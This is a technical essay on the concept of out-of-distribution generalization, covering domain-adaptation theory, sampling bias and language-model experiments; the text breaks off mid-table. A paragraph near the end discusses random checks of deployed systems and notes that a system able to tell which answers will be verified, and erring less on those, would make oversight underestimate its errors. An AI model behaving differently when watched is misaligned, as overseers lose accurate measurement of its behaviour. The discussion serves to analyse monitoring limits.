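A judgment that a single input is out of distribution is meaningful only if it specifies a reference distribution, a representation and an alternative. Suppose the pedestrian detector's engineers want to know whether an image comes from a camera with a cracked lens. The reference distribution is images from intact cameras in customers' cars, assuming that such a distribution exists, and the alternative is images from cameras with cracked lenses. The representation might be the raw pixels or the network's features. A reversible change of representation doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, but features discard information. If they discard the faint line that a crack leaves, no calculation based on them can detect the crack.

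Suppose that an image from a cracked lens is 2,000 times as likely to contain such a line as an image from an intact lens, and that one image in 1,000 comes from a cracked lens. Then the probability that this image came from a cracked lens is 2 / (2 + 0.999), or about 67%. The engineers can check this figure by inspecting the cameras that took such images. They can find out whether the detector misses pedestrians in those images only by comparing its outputs with correct labels.

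## What the label assumes about where data come from

Calling an image from a cracked camera "out-of-distribution" assumes that images from intact cameras have a distribution. People who use the label to explain a drop in performance usually also assume that the test images represented that distribution. Anyone who expects a model to work on new images anyway must assume that something connects them to the old ones. Each of these assumptions can fail separately.

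### Is there a distribution to be outside of?

Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that there are no true distributions from which our data are sampled. In the version published in 2026, they advise researchers to stop assuming such distributions in the social world, where the data points are people.

Höltgen and Williamson argue that the value of p(y|x) depends heavily on choices that people rarely state, even if the distribution is defended as a summary of a real population. For example, the population could be everyone who lives in the United States over 10 or 20 years, with their attributes x and some outcome y, such as whether they default on a loan. Then p(y|x) is the share of people with attributes x who have that outcome, and a bank's dataset is a sample from this population.

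In their example, a bank describes borrowers by income and many other attributes. Only three people among millions fit one very favourable profile, and two of them happen to default. The "true" probability of default for that profile is then 2/3, so a bank that relied on a model matching the distribution perfectly would not lend to such people. But the bank wants the model to capture the general pattern that people with higher incomes default less often, not a ratio that will change as soon as one or two more people fit the profile.

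The example also raises a problem for the idea of shift. Suppose that the two people who defaulted are in the training data, and that the third borrows next year and repays. The default rate for the profile is then 100% in the training data and 0% next year. By the standard definitions this is the most extreme form of concept shift, although nothing about lending or borrowers has changed. With enough recorded attributes, nearly every profile is this rare, and the supposed shift between any two periods can be almost any size.

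The choice of period matters with more ordinary data too. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict people's incomes from US census data. One model in each pair was trained on data from 2017 only and the other on data from 2014 to 2017, and both made predictions for 2018. In the four largest states, about 10% of the predictions from well-tuned pairs differed by at least 10%. But the period hardly affected accuracy, so the choice mattered much more for individuals than for average performance. Some of the disagreement may come from the amount of data, since the model trained on four years had data on more people.

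The choice of which attributes to record also matters. We usually take a person's risk of lung cancer to be the share of similar people who get the disease, but that share depends on what counts as similar. It changes if we take smoking into account, and again if we add diet or country of residence. With enough attributes, the group shrinks to that one person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. If no choice of attributes is the correct one, there is no single p(y|x) for a model to approximate.

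### Learning without a distribution

Höltgen and Williamson offer an explanation of why learning from data works even if there is no distribution. Their version of classical learning theory uses only a finite population, the actual set of cases to which a model is meant to apply.

Imagine an urn with one ball for every case, past and future. Someone draws l balls as the training set, without putting any back, and k balls remain. For each possible draw, we can compare a model's error rate on the training set with its error rate on the remaining balls. The theorem counts the draws in which these differ by more than ε for at least one model in a given class. If k is at least l, and l is greater than 2/ε, the share of such draws is less than

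9 × (2l)ʰ / h! × exp(−ε²l/4)

Here h is the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of points that its models can label yes or no in every possible combination. With h = 10, ε = 0.1 and 50,000 training cases, the share is less than one in a billion, so in almost every possible draw, a model that does well on the training set does about equally well on the rest. With 40,000 cases, the formula gives about 1, which guarantees nothing, so the bound is not a practical guide to how much data to collect.

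The proof slightly modifies Vladimir Vapnik's classical one, and the two results agree as the urn becomes infinitely large. But the new version doesn't involve a true distribution. It concerns errors on cases that someone might encounter, and anyone who uses it must decide which cases are in the urn. It also fits the fact that a loan won't come up again once its outcome is known, whereas the usual theory treats every case as a fresh draw from an unchanging source.

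Still, the theorem only counts possible draws. It doesn't guarantee that the actual training set is a typical one, and nobody drew that set at random from all past and future cases. Höltgen and Williamson point out that treating all draws as equally likely would be an additional assumption. So we still have to ask whether the sample is representative after removing the distribution, though the question becomes more concrete.

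### Does the sample represent the population?

An exact answer exists for averages. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity for the difference between the average of a sample and the average of the finite population it comes from. Applied to a model's mistakes, with l cases in the sample and N in the population, it says

sample error rate − population error rate = ρ × √((N − l)/l) × σ

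The standard deviation σ measures how much the outcome varies across the population. For mistakes it is √(u(1 − u)), where u is the population error rate. The identity's square-root factor depends on how much of the population is in the sample, and is zero if everyone is. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, which is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and being a case the model gets wrong. The identity assumes nothing about probability, because the right-hand side is only an algebraic rearrangement of the left.

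Suppose that a bank will use a program to predict default for 1,000 borrowers, and that the program will be wrong about 200 of them. The bank tests it on 100 borrowers with complete records, who tend to be easier to predict. Then σ = √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and √(900/100) = 3. If ρ = −0.05, the difference is

−0.05 × 3 × 0.4 = −0.06

so the test shows an error rate of 14% instead of 20%. The program is wrong about 14 of the 100 borrowers in the test and 186 of the other 900, nearly 21%.

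The bank can explain the higher error rate without a second distribution, although someone may well say that the new borrowers are out-of-distribution. All 1,000 borrowers belong to one population, and none of them changed between the test and the program's use. We could call the borrowers with complete records P and the whole population Q, but the identity leads to a more useful question about how borrowers got into the test and whether this was related to how easy they were to predict.

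The cause could even be luck. If the bank picked 100 of the 1,000 borrowers at random, it would find 14 or fewer mistakes about 7% of the time. Luck is a much worse explanation in a larger population. With 100,000 borrowers, 10,000 of them in the test, and the same ρ, the difference is still 6 points, but that is about 16 times the standard error of a random sample.

This is why a large sample can be badly misleading. Using a survey conducted around the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that the correlation between taking part and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even with a correlation this small, an estimate based on responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been off by about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of only 400 people would have been as accurate. The usual formula for sampling error would have put the uncertainty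 at a few hundredths of a point.

The correlation ρ also depends on the model. Two models tested on the same 100 borrowers can have different values of ρ, because different borrowers are hard for each model. A sample can therefore be representative for one model and misleading for another, which the standard definition of "out-of-distribution" does not account for.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the biased sample alone, as Meng (2022) acknowledges in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*. The bank would need some of the missing outcomes, or outside knowledge of the population. The identity also requires correct records. If the bank has misrecorded who defaulted, its test result will be wrong for a reason that ρ doesn't capture. Nor does ρ distinguish between causes, since ordinary overfitting also makes it negative when the identity is applied to the training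 set.

### Why an arbitrary target is hopeless

Arjovsky calls out-of-distribution generalization unsolvable without assumptions. Even a perfect sample of P would provide no information about another distribution Q unless the two were related.

Suppose a model must answer yes or no about an input that the training distribution P never produces. The right answer could be "yes" or "no" without any change to the training data. The model would give the same answer in either case, so it would be wrong in one of them. If the test distribution Q consists entirely of such inputs, then for any model there is a way of labelling them that makes all its answers wrong. Averaged over every possible labelling of these inputs, every model is right half the time.

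Models succeed on new inputs because some regularities in the world extend beyond the training data. The curve-fitting program in the braking example did well at speeds outside its training data because the same formula holds at those speeds, although the training data could not have shown this.

According to Arjovsky, a useful assumption must be approximately true in real problems and strong enough to improve a model's predictions. In his example with the variables x₁ and x₂, the same data lead to different choices of variable depending on the assumption. In both training environments x₂ was the better clue, but only x₁ had a fixed relation to the quantity to be predicted. We should rely mostly on x₂ if we assume that new environments will be mixtures of the old ones, but ignore it and use x₁ if we assume that a relation that has varied may vary much more.

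Training for the worst case doesn't avoid the choice. Robust optimization, a common method, minimizes the largest error over the training environments. Arjovsky shows that, under some technical conditions, this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of their errors, so it also relies on x₂. The method protects against shifts to environments between the training ones, but not to one where the relation reverses.

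### What a guarantee would need

The best-known attempt to state what must connect P and Q is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the labelled email of current users and has to work for a new user, whose email has no labels yet. In this report's notation, and leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound for a filter f from a class H of possible filters is

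R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

R_P(f) is the filter's error rate for the current users, which they can estimate from their own labelled email. The divergence d(P, Q) uses pairs of filters in H to measure how different the two kinds of email are. ½d is the largest difference, over all such pairs, between how often the two filters disagree on the current users' email and how often they disagree on the new user's. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single filter in H can achieve.

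To prove the bound, let h* be the filter that achieves λ. If f is wrong about one of the new user's emails, either h* is wrong about it too or f and h* disagree. So R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which f and h* disagree on the new user's email. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the current users' email. On the current users' email, f and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, since λ = R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*).

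For example, suppose the filter errs on 3% of the current users' email and ½d is 5%. If some filter in the class has error rates of 1% for the current users and 2% for the new user, then λ is at most 3%, and the first filter will err on at most 3% + 5% + 3% = 11% of the new user's email.

One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled email alone by training a program to guess whether an email came from the current users or the new one. If the best program of a suitable kind has error rate e on equal numbers of emails from each source, then ½d = 1 − 2e. The 5% in the example corresponds to a program that is right 52.5% of the time. Finding the best program is computationally intractable for most classes of program, so in practice people use the best one they can find, which may make the estimate too low.

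But λ depends on the new user's labels. Suppose that the same newsletters make up 20% of everyone's email, and that the current users consider them spam while the new user wants to read them. A filter must misclassify each newsletter for either the current users or the new user, so λ is at least 20% and the bound rises to at least 28%. The divergence stays the same because the emails have not changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the "inestimable adaptability term", though it also reports a method for estimating it consistently once some target labels are available.

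The bound is only an upper limit, so a large divergence doesn't mean that the filter will fail. The new user may get mail in unfamiliar styles that the filter happens to sort correctly. People who explain a failure by saying that the inputs looked different are pointing to the divergence, but a large divergence doesn't always cause errors, and λ can be large even when the divergence is small.

### Similar inputs and a fixed rule

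*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that λ can be large even when the inputs look alike and the labelling rule stays the same. Its counterexample uses points on a line, which we can picture as houses on a street.

Suppose the houses are numbered from 1 to 1,000 and the river runs behind the even-numbered ones. All of the even-numbered houses have flooded and none of the odd-numbered ones have. An insurer has data only from the odd-numbered houses and wants to predict flooding for the even-numbered ones. Its programs can only choose a cut-off and predict floods for all house numbers below it.

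One fixed rule links house number to flooding, so the change from odd to even numbers is pure covariate shift. The two sets of inputs also look nearly identical, because any stretch of the street contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones. The program with the fewest errors on the training data predicts no floods anywhere, which is right for every odd-numbered house and wrong for every even-numbered one. A different cut-off would predict flooding correctly for every even-numbered house, but no cut-off works for both sides of the street, and λ is 100%.

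Ben-David and colleagues prove that, without target labels, no learning method can guarantee success by assuming only covariate shift and similar source and target inputs. Assuming covariate shift and a small λ isn't enough either if the inputs may differ greatly. They also give pairs of tasks that a learner can't tell apart using its data, where re-weighting the training examples helps a lot in one task and does a lot of harm in the other.

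Some methods try to avoid the problem by learning features on which P and Q look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error on P is low, yet adaptation still fails. A pedestrian detector could fail this way if a method that makes night images resemble daytime images matched lampposts at night with pedestrians by day. The overall distributions of features would still look the same.

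Unlabelled target data are still useful. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they describe settings where most of those data can be unlabelled target examples, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

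### Which variables someone recorded

How a shift is classified also depends on how people describe the data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states the covariate-shift assumption in terms of the features a learner observes, so changing the features can change whether the assumption holds.

Suppose two towns have the same mix of ages and sexes, but 20% of people smoke in the first and 50% in the second. In both towns, 2% of smokers and 0.2% of non-smokers get lung cancer over some period. A hospital in the first town trains a program to predict the disease, and a hospital in the second town uses it.

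| What the hospitals record | Risk in the first town | Risk in the second town | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and smoking | 2% for smokers, 0.2% for others | The same | Covariate shift: more smokers |
| Age and sex only | 0.56% | 1.1% | Concept shift: same inputs, different risk |

The people and the disease are the same in both rows. If the hospitals record smoking, the program can keep its rule, and re-weighting can adjust its average error rate for the larger number of smokers. If they record only age and sex, the inputs from the two towns are indistinguishable, so re-weighting changes nothing and someone in the second town has to count cases of the disease.

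Recording more variables can create a concept shift rather than turn one into covariate shift. In Arjovsky's example, someone who records only x₁ and the quantity to be predicted sees no shift, because the relation between the two is the same in every environment. If they also record x₂, they see a concept shift, because the best prediction from x₁ and x₂ together is different in each environment.

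Recording many details about each input can also make it impossible to check whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift. Ben-David and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will hardly ever appear in both the training and the test data. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift. If a photograph occurs only once, nobody can observe that p(y|x) changed for it. People who call such a change "concept shift" are grouping photographs by some notion of similarity, and the data alone do not determine which notion to use.

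### What defenders can say

All models simplify, and defenders of distributions can fairly say that treating data as draws from one has been useful enough to justify the simplification. Höltgen and Williamson agree that the assumption works well for gambling and pseudo-random number generators. A roulette wheel seems to have true probabilities because almost nothing a player can learn about it would lead to better predictions than those probabilities give. Höltgen and Williamson also suggest that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be harmless.

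People also create some distributions on purpose. Meng distinguishes three kinds of probability. Design probability comes from a random procedure that someone carried out, such as drawing names for a survey. We attribute "divine" probability to nature or God when we say that a process generated the data. "Device" probability is a tool for expressing assumptions, prior beliefs and compromises. When engineers shuffle a dataset and set part of it aside, design probability justifies treating the held-out images as representative of that dataset. Extending the claim to all streets, or to next year, requires one of the other kinds.

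Meng still considers a true probability sample a useful idealization for approximation, but not one to take literally, because even a carefully designed survey has incomplete lists and people who don't answer. The same could be said of P. The finite-population theorem supports this view to some extent, because it leaves the mathematics almost unchanged. Its advantage is that people have to say which population they mean, which matters most when a model makes decisions about individuals. Pretending that there is a distribution may do little harm when the goal is to estimate average accuracy in a stable setting.

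Researchers can also test whether a setting is stable. Höltgen and Williamson trained models on census data from 2014 and found that accuracy fell with each later year, which is evidence against a single unchanging distribution. Researchers can compare the inputs of two periods without labels. With a few hundred labelled cases chosen at random from the target, they can estimate R_Q without knowing λ. If a model's true error rate on the target is 20%, 400 such cases will usually give an estimate within 4 percentage points of it. These tests cover only the periods and places sampled, so a model may pass all of them and still fail next year.

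The practical worries would remain even without the assumption that data are i.i.d. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It doesn't assume that data are i.i.d., so it has no training distribution from which later data could shift, and its total error has a limit that depends on how simple the truth is. Yet one of its hypotheses could match the truth for as long as mistakes are harmless, then give a wrong answer when a mistake would be catastrophic. People who work on AI safety often discuss this danger under the name "distribution shift". Training, where wrong answers have no consequences, still differs from use, where they do, even though there is no shift in the literal sense.

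Random checks during use help with part of the problem. If people choose at random which of a system's answers to verify, the verified answers represent the others, whatever distribution the training data came from. The checks can estimate averages, such as the error rate, but they are likely to miss rare disasters. If one answer in 100,000 is catastrophic, 1,000 random checks have about a 1% chance of including one. The checks also have to be unpredictable. If a system can tell which answers people will verify and makes fewer mistakes on those, ρ in Meng's identity is negative and the measured error rate is too low, even though people chose the answers at random.

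## Language models: a label applied after the result

The makers of a pedestrian detector can count the night scenes in their training images. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Most developers keep that text secret, so nobody outside the developer can do a similar check.

It is hard to say what the training distribution P is, even for someone who has the training text. Most models get further training after they learn to predict text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The model's attempts are then part of its training data, and they change as the model changes. So a finished model has learned from several distributions, some of which existed only during training.

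Prompts also recombine familiar parts. Suppose someone asks for a limerick about Bayes' theorem that mentions a vegetable in every line. The training text probably contains many limericks, explanations of the theorem and mentions of vegetables, but not this combination. Whether the request counts as new depends on whether we compare whole texts or their parts. Ten thousand subjects, a thousand kinds of task, a hundred styles and a hundred extra conditions allow 100 billion combinations, so a model could learn from every part and still see very few of the combinations.

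Training and use also have different standards of success. A language model's training loss measures how well it predicts text, while its users want correct answers. If 60% of the web pages that pose a certain riddle give the same wrong answer, a model that predicts those pages perfectly will favour that answer, even though the riddle is well within the training distribution.

### Explaining a failure afterwards

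Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, used the label in a typical way in a podcast interview released in March 2026. The LessWrong post *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* contains lightly edited excerpts. Howard describes working on new problems and seeing a model go from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid" several times a day. Howard's explanation is that the conversation has fallen outside the training distribution, where a model behaves like a fitted curve that shoots off in a wild direction beyond its data. (In the braking example, this depended on which program did the predicting.)

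Howard also explains successes. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust, Howard called this interpolation between Rust programs and existing compilers. Some specific evidence supports this. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, had made a design choice that he now considers a mistake. According to Howard, Claude's compiler was the only other one with the same choice. This is good evidence that Claude reused part of Lattner's design, but it doesn't show how Claude produced the rest.

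If every failure is called out-of-distribution and every success is called interpolation, no result can count against the theory. Howard concedes part of the problem, saying the training distribution is so large that nobody yet knows the limits of interpolation.

A commenter on the post objected more directly that if "inside the training distribution" includes any abstract recombination of everything people have written, it is unclear what would be outside it. One can always say after a failure that the prompt must have been outside, but this "explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". The commenter wasn't sure that they can be.

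Suppose someone labels 100 prompts before a model answers them, 30 as out-of-distribution and 70 as in-distribution. If the model then fails on 18 of the 30 (60%) and 7 of the 70 (10%), the labels helped predict failure. If the same person instead waits for the answers, then labels the 25 failures out-of-distribution and the rest in-distribution, the failure rates become 100% and 0%. These rates look better, but labeling the prompts this way guarantees them.

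Even when the prompts are sorted in advance, the comparison needs prompts of similar difficulty that differ in how well the training data cover them. Otherwise, the 30 prompts might simply be harder, and "difficult" would be as good a label as "out-of-distribution".

The commenter thought most failures happened because the model lacked information about the problem and about what the user wanted. This is easier to test, because the user can supply the missing information and ask again. If the same model then succeeds, its training data can't have been the only obstacle. A defender of the label could reply that the extra information made the prompt a different input, one that is in distribution. But unless the defender can say beforehand which information will do this, they are again applying the label after seeing the result.

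In another online discussion, a sceptic about language models complained that "outside the training distribution" can mean anything from slightly unfamiliar inputs to every problem people can think about. The phrase then becomes a catch-all for whatever people can do and language models can't. The sceptic added that a vague description doesn't make the weakness unreal or easy to overcome, which seems right. Poor spatial reasoning, for example, could come from an unsuitable architecture, a shortage of examples, or the lack of the visual experience that people have from birth. A model may have the weakness even if no one can tell these causes apart.

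In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Shashwat Goel (writing as shash42) proposes dropping the two categories and describes generalization as "a continuous spectrum" that depends on how far a task is from what a model has seen and how much training it had on nearby tasks. Goel points out that developers who know only a description of a benchmark can now improve a model's score on it by paying people to create similar data or having models transform existing data. A new set of test questions may therefore be much less novel than it looks. Thinking for longer before answering can also extend what a model can do, so how far it can generalize isn't fixed when training ends.

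Whether a prompt is out-of-distribution is more plausibly a matter of degree than of a sharp boundary, especially when the prompt combines familiar parts. But "it was too far from the training data" can be just as empty as "it was out-of-distribution" if people infer the distance from the failure itself. The explanation becomes testable once someone measures the distance independently of the failure.

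### Predicting failures from how common a task is

The strongest case for the label comes from research that made predictions in advance. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that because language models learn to predict internet text, they should do worse on tasks that are rare in that text, even when those tasks are no more complex than common ones.

Shift ciphers are their main example. A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same method works for every shift from 1 to 25, but people use some shifts more often than others. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious illustration, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to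 hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

The team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift. The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences correctly at the three common shifts and fewer than 3% at every other shift. GPT-3.5 got 21% right at a shift of 13 and none at any other.

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Similar but rarer task | GPT-4's accuracy |
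|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | 39% | Translate into an invented variant | 13% |

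Difficulty doesn't easily explain these gaps. A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can decode a shift of 2. Reversing an order isn't hard in itself either. In a useful control, GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order. C4 mentions those two orders about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

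Versions of Pig Latin treat most words identically but add different syllables to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another large text collection, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the version with "-way", 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay" and 8 with "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at translating into these versions rose with their frequency, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common.

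Their second prediction was that models would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. By Bayes' rule, the best guess at an output is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(output) shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly may consider several outputs possible. Suppose that the coded message fits the right sentence ten times as well as some wrong sentence, by the model's estimate, but that the wrong sentence is a hundred times as common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then wins by ten to one. As predicted, GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a shift of 13 fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for sentences with improbable words in a scrambled order. (The team doesn't claim that models actually carry out this calculation.)

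These experiments meet the commenter's demand, since someone who knew the theory and had counted how often each task appears could have predicted most of the failures. They also compare tasks of similar difficulty. But the predictions depend on frequency, and even a very rare task is still inside the distribution. People do occasionally use a shift of 2, for example. "Rare in the training text" therefore describes the result better than "out-of-distribution".

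The counts also come from public collections of text, not from GPT-4's training data. This difference might explain why GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents, with relatively more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody without access to the training text can check it.

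### What happened with reasoning models

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible. They didn't prompt the models to work step by step. The following year, they tested an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 had similar scores on the common and rare versions of all five tasks compared. It got 100% of acronyms right when they were formed from first letters and 99.9% when they were formed from second letters.

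Someone who had labelled second-letter acronyms "out-of-distribution" because GPT-4 failed at them would have expected o1 to fail too. The extra training o1 received may have brought the task into its distribution, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what that training contained. The model may instead have learned a general way of working through such tasks and needed no examples of this one.

Frequency still mattered on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With shift ciphers, o1 decoded ordinary sentences about equally well at shifts of 13 and 12, but did better at 13 when the sentences were less probable. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

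On ciphers and acronyms, o1 produced far more text before answering the rare version than the common one, even where its accuracy did not differ. On the other three tasks, the amounts were nearly the same. The original predictions were therefore still partly right, but o1's accuracy on the easier problems would not have shown this.

Changing the prompt can also help with rare tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method in which language models work out instructions for a task. For shift ciphers, it helped most at the less common shifts. The paper suggests that the instructions prevent some errors by explaining how to continue from "z" to "a". Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably with these instructions, but GPT-4o did worse, often because it got the positions of "s" and "t" wrong.

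The instructions did not change either model's training. Rare shifts were presumably uncommon in both models' training text, yet one model improved and the other got worse. Frequency can help predict which tasks models will do badly on, but finding the faulty step requires looking at the mistakes.

### Small models with known training data

Researchers can avoid guessing about P by training a model from scratch on artificial data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this with small language models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025). The models learned to transform short strings of letters, for example by replacing each letter with one further along in the alphabet or by moving the letters around in a circle. The training examples included a chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps written out before the answer.

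Because the team knew exactly what the training data contained, they could change one thing at a time. They tested the models on new combinations of transformations, on strings of a new length and on prompts in a new format. The models were highly accurate on tasks like those in training, but accuracy dropped close to zero on some of the new combinations. Further training on a small number of the new cases quickly restored accuracy. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution.

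In these experiments, the label "out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning, and the experimenters can apply it before they see the model's answers. The results also show that a model can write out plausible steps without having learned a general procedure.

The implications for large models are much less clear. A small model that trains on a few regular transformations can do well by learning each combination separately, so nothing in its training rewards a more general method. A large model trains on a huge variety of tasks, and a general method may be the easiest way to do well on many of them. o1 made few errors on several rare tasks that GPT-4 failed, which is some evidence for this. But o1 still had trouble with harder versions of the rare tasks, which suggests that greater size and variety don't remove the problem entirely. A better test would vary the number of transformations in training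 to find out when, if ever, models begin to combine them correctly.

### Open problems and an unseen method

The label is especially hard to apply in advance to research, where nobody has published the answers. Suppose a developer gives a model 4,000 unsolved mathematics problems and the model solves 360 (9%).

Whether these problems count as out-of-distribution depends on whether they are judged by their solutions or their ingredients. The training data can't have contained the solutions, so by the first criterion the problems are out-of-distribution and the model should fail on all of them. The definitions and many of the relevant techniques are in published mathematics, which makes the problems in-distribution by the second criterion and gives reason to expect success. The model solves only 9% of the problems, and neither criterion helps to predict which ones.

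In the podcast, Howard said mathematicians had told him that AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems combined closely related ideas that people already had. One might describe the 360 solutions in this example the same way. But to predict results this way, somebody would have to judge which ideas a problem needs before seeing the proof. Another commenter on *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* suggested that hard problems often require combining three to five ideas, and become much easier as other people publish the missing ones. Mathematicians could test a version of this by estimating, before a model starts, how many new ideas each problem is likely to need. If the estimates predicted the model's successes, they would be more useful than labeling each problem "in" or "out" of distribution.

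A similar problem arises when the label is applied to failures. Suppose two models each try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither has seen. One achieves 15% of the human method's gain and the other achieves 3%.

Calling the method out-of-distribution does not fully explain this failure, because the method was equally new to both models, yet one made five times as much progress as the other. To test how much the unfamiliarity mattered, researchers could describe the method to the same models and repeat the trial. If the models then matched the human result, the missing idea was the main obstacle. If they still fell short, some of the difficulty must lie elsewhere, perhaps in carrying out the idea, choosing experiments or judging the results.

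A mathematics problem can be hard because nobody knows the right idea, even if its proof is easy to check. Research on training methods often depends on noisy and expensive experiments. This difference may matter more than how new the problems are, and comparing them as "out-of-distribution" problems hides it.

### Estimating overlap with the training data

Some researchers have tried to replace guesses about the training distribution with measurements. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It has about 40,000 pairs, each made up of a category and a photograph of an everyday scene or city street. For each pair, a model has to say whether the photograph contains an object of that category, such as a car.

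Most of the categories are ordinary. Lin and colleagues count a pair of an image and a category as out-of-distribution if the object has little to do with the main subject of the image or appears in an unusual form. To find such pairs, they used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each category matches its image. They flagged a pair if its score was low or if another category matched the image better, and people checked samples of the results. The hard set contains the pairs that both models flagged.

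For open models, the team searched the training data for material similar to a set of flagged pairs comparable to those in the benchmark. They call the set out-of-distribution for a model if at most 5% of the pairs have a match in its training corpus, using the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share. By their calculation, 49 of 50 models meet this test, from which they infer that at least about 89% of comparable models would. In a further statistical test, the benchmark's flagged pairs had nearly the same distribution as this set.

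This is an attempt to look at the training data, but the result depends on what counts as a match. A photograph of a street with a half-hidden car may have no close match in a corpus that contains millions of cars. The paper also lists COCO, one of the benchmark's sources, among the datasets that developers often use to train vision-language models. The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, which are separate from the training images but come from the same collection. Those images are therefore close to in-distribution for some models when judged by source, even though they are out-of-distribution by the paper's definition.

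Most models' accuracy was 20% to 30% lower on the hard set than on ordinary pairs, and GPT-4o's was 26% lower. Lin and colleagues could not inspect the closed models' training data. They take the drops in those models' accuracy, which were in the same range as the open models', as a sign that the hard pairs are out-of-distribution for the closed models too.

That inference is circular if we also use "out-of-distribution" to explain the drop. The drop could instead come from how the pairs were chosen. CLIP and BLIP-2 were used to select pairs that were hard for them, and small or partly hidden objects would be hard for most models even if the training data contained plenty of them. Prompting the models to work step by step raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10% for three of the model families tested, without any change to their training. The benchmark is still useful for finding objects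 that models miss, which matters a good deal for a self-driving car, but it gives weaker evidence about why models miss them.

### Measuring unusual activity inside a model

Another approach is to examine how a model processes an input. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders. At a given stage of processing, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe x with a few active features, z, out of thousands, and to reconstruct x from them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognize.

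The idea is that unusual inputs should need more features to describe them, or lead to worse reconstructions, or both. The team combines these signs in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Dz is the reconstruction, so the first term measures the reconstruction error relative to s, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. In the second term, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it was active. The logarithm gives more weight to rare features. With natural logarithms, a feature active in 1% of the examples gets a weight of about 4.6, and one active in half of them gets 0.

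The team started with a known P by training a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected these stories to contain no spelling mistakes, so text with typos was clearly new to the model. As the share of words with a typo increased, the number of active features at the layer they examined rose almost steadily. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

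They then added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy without added typos | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
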